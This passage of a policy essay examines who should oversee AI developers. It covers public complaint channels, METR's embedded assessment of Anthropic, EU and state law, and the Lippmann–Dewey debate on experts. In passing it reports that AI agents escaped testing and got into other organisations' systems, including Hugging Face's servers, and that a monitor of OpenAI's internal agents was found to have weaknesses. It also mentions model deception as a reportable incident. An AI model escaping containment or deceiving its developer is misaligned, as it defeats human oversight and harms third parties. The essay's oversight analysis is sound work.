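All these intermediaries can become dependent on the companies they are supposed to watch. News organisations are the clearest case, because some sell their articles to AI developers and others are suing them. The Washington Post has a partnership with OpenAI and still published its test of ChatGPT's voter guides. The Canadian Press, which has reported on the Tumbler Ridge suits, is itself suing OpenAI over copyright. These relationships don't make the reporting wrong, but readers should know about them. A company that pays for a citizens'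 assembly has more direct influence over it, much as the Gujarat factories had over the auditors they paid.

Testers' attention is also scarce. At least four organisations tested chatbots on the 2026 elections, including the think tank ISD, which collected 2,400 answers for ten states. Errors in chatbots' advice on tenancy law could be just as common but attract no testers, because there is no election to put them in the news.

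People who don't complain may be the largest gap. For *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared consumer complaints with records of victims in several fraud and deception cases. Areas with many Black and Hispanic residents produced fewer complaints per victim than other areas. An intermediary that relied only on complaints would therefore focus on the wrong places.

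AI probably makes this worse, because some of the people it harms never learn that it was involved. A job applicant whom a program rejects may get the same email as any other rejected applicant. Intermediaries have to look for such cases, as the election testers did when they repeated their questions in Spanish. Most Spanish-speaking voters would not have known that English speakers got more answers.

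### The least the public has to know

For complaint-triggered oversight to work, a person needs to know four things:

- An AI system was involved.
- The harm may be somebody's responsibility, and not just bad luck or the user's own mistake.
- The evidence is worth keeping, especially the conversation itself, the date and the name of the product.
- There is at least one organisation that will either deal with the complaint or pass it to one that can.

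A course can't provide the first, because the deployer has to disclose it, as studios have to for writers. The other three are short enough to fit on a poster, and people could look up the last one when they needed it. Not everyone has to know them, as long as some people in every affected group do. This is a much easier target than teaching most adults to evaluate AI.

Every chatbot could have a button that saves the conversation and, with the user's permission, sends a copy to an independent complaints body. People would still have to notice that something was wrong, but they would no longer have to remember where to report it. With the reports collected in one place, the complaints body could also see patterns that might otherwise be visible only to the developer.

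## Tasks that need expert access or legal powers

Even a perfect complaints system would miss some of the most important facts about AI developers. Users can't see whether a company cut its safety testing short, or whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. Finding these problems takes experts with access to the company's models and records, and they may need legal powers to get that access.

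### Four questions for assigning a task

Four questions help to decide who should do a particular piece of oversight:

- Does the company hold evidence that outsiders can't see?
- Does judging the evidence take specialist skill?
- Could serious harm happen before the public can react?
- Does anyone need to force the company to act, for example to hand over documents or pay?

If the answer to all four questions is no, ordinary people can do the job. Each yes adds a requirement. If the evidence is hidden, whoever does the job needs access to it. If it is technical, the job needs evaluators, the specialist bodies that test models or examine a developer's internal evidence. If harm could come before any complaint, someone has to inspect routinely. If the company has good reason to refuse, the job needs a body with legal powers.

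| Task | Hidden evidence? | Specialist skill? | Harm first? | Force needed? | Best suited | What the public contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Partly | For the estimates | Yes | Yes | Legislatures, with expert advice | Values, through votes, consultations and assemblies |
| Reporting everyday harm | Rarely | No | Sometimes | No | Users and complaints bodies | The reports themselves |
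| Measuring dangerous abilities | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Evaluators | Support for funding and testing rules |
| Inspecting confidential evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators, or evaluators with a legal right of access | Tips from employees, pressure to publish findings |
| Halting a release | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators and courts | A say, through elections, in the grounds for halting |
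| Compensating victims | Partly | Sometimes | It already has | Yes | Courts | Saved evidence, claims, jury service |

Setting acceptable risk requires a value judgment as well as a technical estimate, and experts can provide only the estimate. Suppose they estimate that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one. Some people would treat the model like any other product expected to kill one person. Others would refuse the risk because they think a single disaster on that scale is far worse than 10,000 separate accidents that each kill one person. More testing could improve the estimate, but it couldn't settle that disagreement.

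Britain faced the same problem with nuclear power. Frank Layfield, who led the long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable so that people could discuss them. The regulator's response, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), proposed that no large industrial plant should expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Residents can have a view on that limit without understanding reactors.

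Measuring dangerous abilities can require knowledge that should not be taught in a public course. For example, testers need to know a lot about biological weapons to find out whether a model can help someone make one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If AI helps to build better AI, everyone else has less time to notice a dangerous fault and respond.

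Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR assessed Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

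METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, progress without AI's extra help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

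The main measurement used an index that combines many test scores. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. Readers need some statistical training to follow this argument, and a general AI course wouldn't teach anyone enough to settle it.

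Even a trained reader could not have reached METR's result independently, because only Anthropic had the scores of the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores rule out that reading.

Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said much of this evidence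 could be interpreted in several ways, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR had also examined Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

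Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic had its own data and could have reached the same conclusion without METR.

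### Access that a company can withdraw

METR could do all this because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic kept control of the terms. Midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could report this but could not insist on the check.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some safety information could help malicious actors or rivals. It therefore gives evaluators "employee-like access" and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, though each company can choose which ones.

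Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with ties that close might have to withdraw. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

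The criticism about staffing is hard to dismiss, because two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work to cover the research of one of the world's largest AI companies. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. There is little sign of this so far, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months after the critical review in May. But an evaluator that fears losing access may soften a finding without being asked.

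The terms vary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right to approve publication. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

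Even a parliament may be unable to get information that a company withholds from the public. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they have few practical means of punishing a refusal, especially by a company based in California. The US Congress is better placed because courts can enforce its subpoenas. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

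METR can investigate and judge Anthropic within limits the company sets, but it can't penalise the company or make it change. For that, it depends on publicity, Anthropic's willingness to follow its own policy, or a public authority acting on its findings.

### What the European Union can compel

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

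The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of $40 billion up to $1.2 billion. That is twice what OpenAI would lose in a year if all 2.5 million people who signed up to QuitGPT cancelled paid subscriptions. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model, so a company can't answer it as Anthropic answered the Commons committee.

The first major test may come soon. By mid-October, the Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies' agents got into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still examining the companies' answers.

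The Act may not cover these incidents, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about its scope. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in training or tests when they got out. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when it reached Hugging Face's servers, while the companies could reply that they never intended to test anything there.

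Even after a successful investigation, the public would not see all the evidence, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Citizens would again rely on someone else's account of it. But unlike reviewers whom a developer invites, the Commission can continue its inquiry without the developer's consent.

### California's lawsuit and the state laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that inadequate safeguards made such an attack foreseeable. The case is weeks old, and these are still allegations.

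Governments can sue in some cases where few private individuals could. The attack did no obvious harm to ChatGPT's subscribers, so few of them would have had grounds to sue. A state can sue on behalf of residents who share an interest in safer testing but have suffered no individual loss, and it can use the same powers of discovery as the families suing OpenAI. However, a suit still comes after the event, and a court may take years to order any changes.

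State laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, are meant to work earlier. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Similar to California's |
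| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Can the authority block a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum European fine equals about 11 days' revenue and a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes'. Even the combined penalties for several violations of SB 53 would be small. The damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

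SB 53 also lets each large developer write its own safety framework. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework or making false statements about it, but has little power over a company whose framework is weak. The law's incident reporting rules also have gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which helps explain why the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside the law. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

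New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. President Trump's order against state AI laws directs the federal government to challenge such laws in court, but it has not repealed either act, because only Congress or a court can override a state law.

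The United States therefore has weaker provision for halting a release than for any other task in the first table. A judge might block a particular release, but someone would first have to learn about the danger and persuade the court in time.

### The case against relying on experts

Specialist bodies can come to see an industry's problems as the industry does, which is usually called regulatory capture. The bank supervisors whom Amodei offers as a model illustrate this risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, why its supervisors had missed the danger. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and hesitated to raise concerns with their own superiors. Those supervisors had the advantages of legal powers and a public employer, which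 METR lacks.

Experts who are independent of a company can also make the same mistakes as its staff. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The team changed its mind when it saw the data, but a team that shares the industry's expectations may not always know which data to ask for.

A second evaluator helps less if it has the same blind spots. Suppose each of two evaluators misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from an assumption that both share, the figure rises to about 11%:

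$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{0.90}\right)^2 \approx 0.11$$

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real in a small field whose members read the same papers and often share offices.

The most basic objection is that experts may present value judgments as technical findings. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No measurement shows why 51 deaths should count and 49 should not. It therefore matters who makes these choices. Kun cites research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues which found that people who build AI can have different priorities from the general population.

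*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for talk of "verifying" safety. It says companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. On this view, an official who announces that a model has "passed its audit" would be reporting a judgement call as if it were a measurement.

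### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of the world because nobody has time to study most of it. He wanted bureaus of experts to supply government departments with reliable information, and thought the experts would be independent only if officials could not cut off their funding, dismiss them or deny them access to the facts.

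METR does reasonably well on the first condition, since Anthropic doesn't pay it. It fails the other two, because Anthropic can end METR's access and decides which files METR may discuss.

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann argued that ordinary citizens could not direct policy, but that in a dispute they could look for rough signs of which side deserved support, such as a willingness to submit to an open inquiry. This is a realistic aim for civic AI literacy. A voter who can't assess a benchmark can still ask who chose the evaluator, what the company redacted and what it did after an unwelcome finding.

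In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but feared that a class of experts would lose touch with the people it served and develop interests of its own. Dewey wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He argued that most citizens needed to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, but didn't need to carry out the inquiries themselves. This called for better education and public discussion.

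The historian Michael Schudson has argued that later writers exaggerated this debate, since Dewey admired Lippmann's work and neither wanted experts to rule. Their views are also easier to reconcile when oversight is divided into tasks. Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches applies well to everyday harm, because people who get a wrong answer or an unexplained rejection know things that an evaluator doesn't. It also applies to deciding how much risk is acceptable, since everyone has to live with the result. Lippmann's case for relying on experts is much stronger when an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, because the public hasn't yet felt any harm and, by the time it does, it may be too late to fix the problem.

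Dewey worried that experts would lose touch with the needs of the people they serve. This is harder to prevent when AI companies also decide which complaints to hear. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that company-run consultations are not enough and that people also need "public contestability", the ability to challenge a decision collectively. They say this requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and sources of information that the company doesn't control.

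In the METR assessment, the separation of powers was the weakest of Cohen and Suzor's three conditions. Anthropic chose its examiner, set the terms and decided what the public could read. A regulator with a right of entry would separate those roles, but the other two conditions would still matter, because outsiders must also be able to challenge the regulator.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that even if AI performed every task perfectly, people would still have to decide what it should be for. A society could keep a few experts who understood its AI systems and still leave everyone else with no way to get an explanation or a remedy. Yao therefore thinks AI literacy isn't enough on its own, because skilled users can't repair a system that gives them no role. But an appeals process is also of little use to people who have never learned to use one. In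 Yao's view, the ability to challenge AI must be shared by the people it affects, intermediaries such as teachers and lawyers, and public institutions.

### Keeping experts answerable

The simplest safeguard is to make experts publish their reasons. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly to a developer. The November assessment only partly achieved this. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew where they had to trust it. Where secrecy is justified, a second team could read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with the first. It would help if some of the second team came from outside AI, because people in the same field can share blind spots.

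Independent funding is easy to arrange if a legislature wants it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, charges compulsory fees to the financial firms it supervises, so a bank that dislikes a finding can't stop paying. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would raise $40 million a year. A public body could then assign the evaluators, which would remove the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

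Complaint rights would let the public trigger an investigation without having to conduct it. In Britain, certain consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the regulator must say within 90 days what it will do and why. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, made one about payment protection insurance in 2005 after noticing a pattern in the problems people reported. Banks had sold the insurance to many people who could never have claimed on it. Regulators used powers that neither the public nor the charity had to investigate and ban some of the selling practices, and customers eventually got back more than £38 billion.

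That process took well over a decade, which would be far too slow for a dangerous model. It would suit everyday harms better. The AI Act could adopt it fairly easily by opening its complaint procedure for general-purpose models to consumer groups.

Legislators could also review evidence that the public can't see. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret material about the intelligence agencies and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. A similar committee with a legal right to developers' evidence could have read METR's full report and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. One flaw in the British system is that the prime minister can have material removed from the committee's reports, and developers should not have that power over an AI committee's reports.

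Expert bodies should also have to ask the legislature to renew their powers every few years, and give it a record of which of their warnings proved right. Legislators would need their own technical advice to judge that record. The US Congress used to get such advice from its Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.
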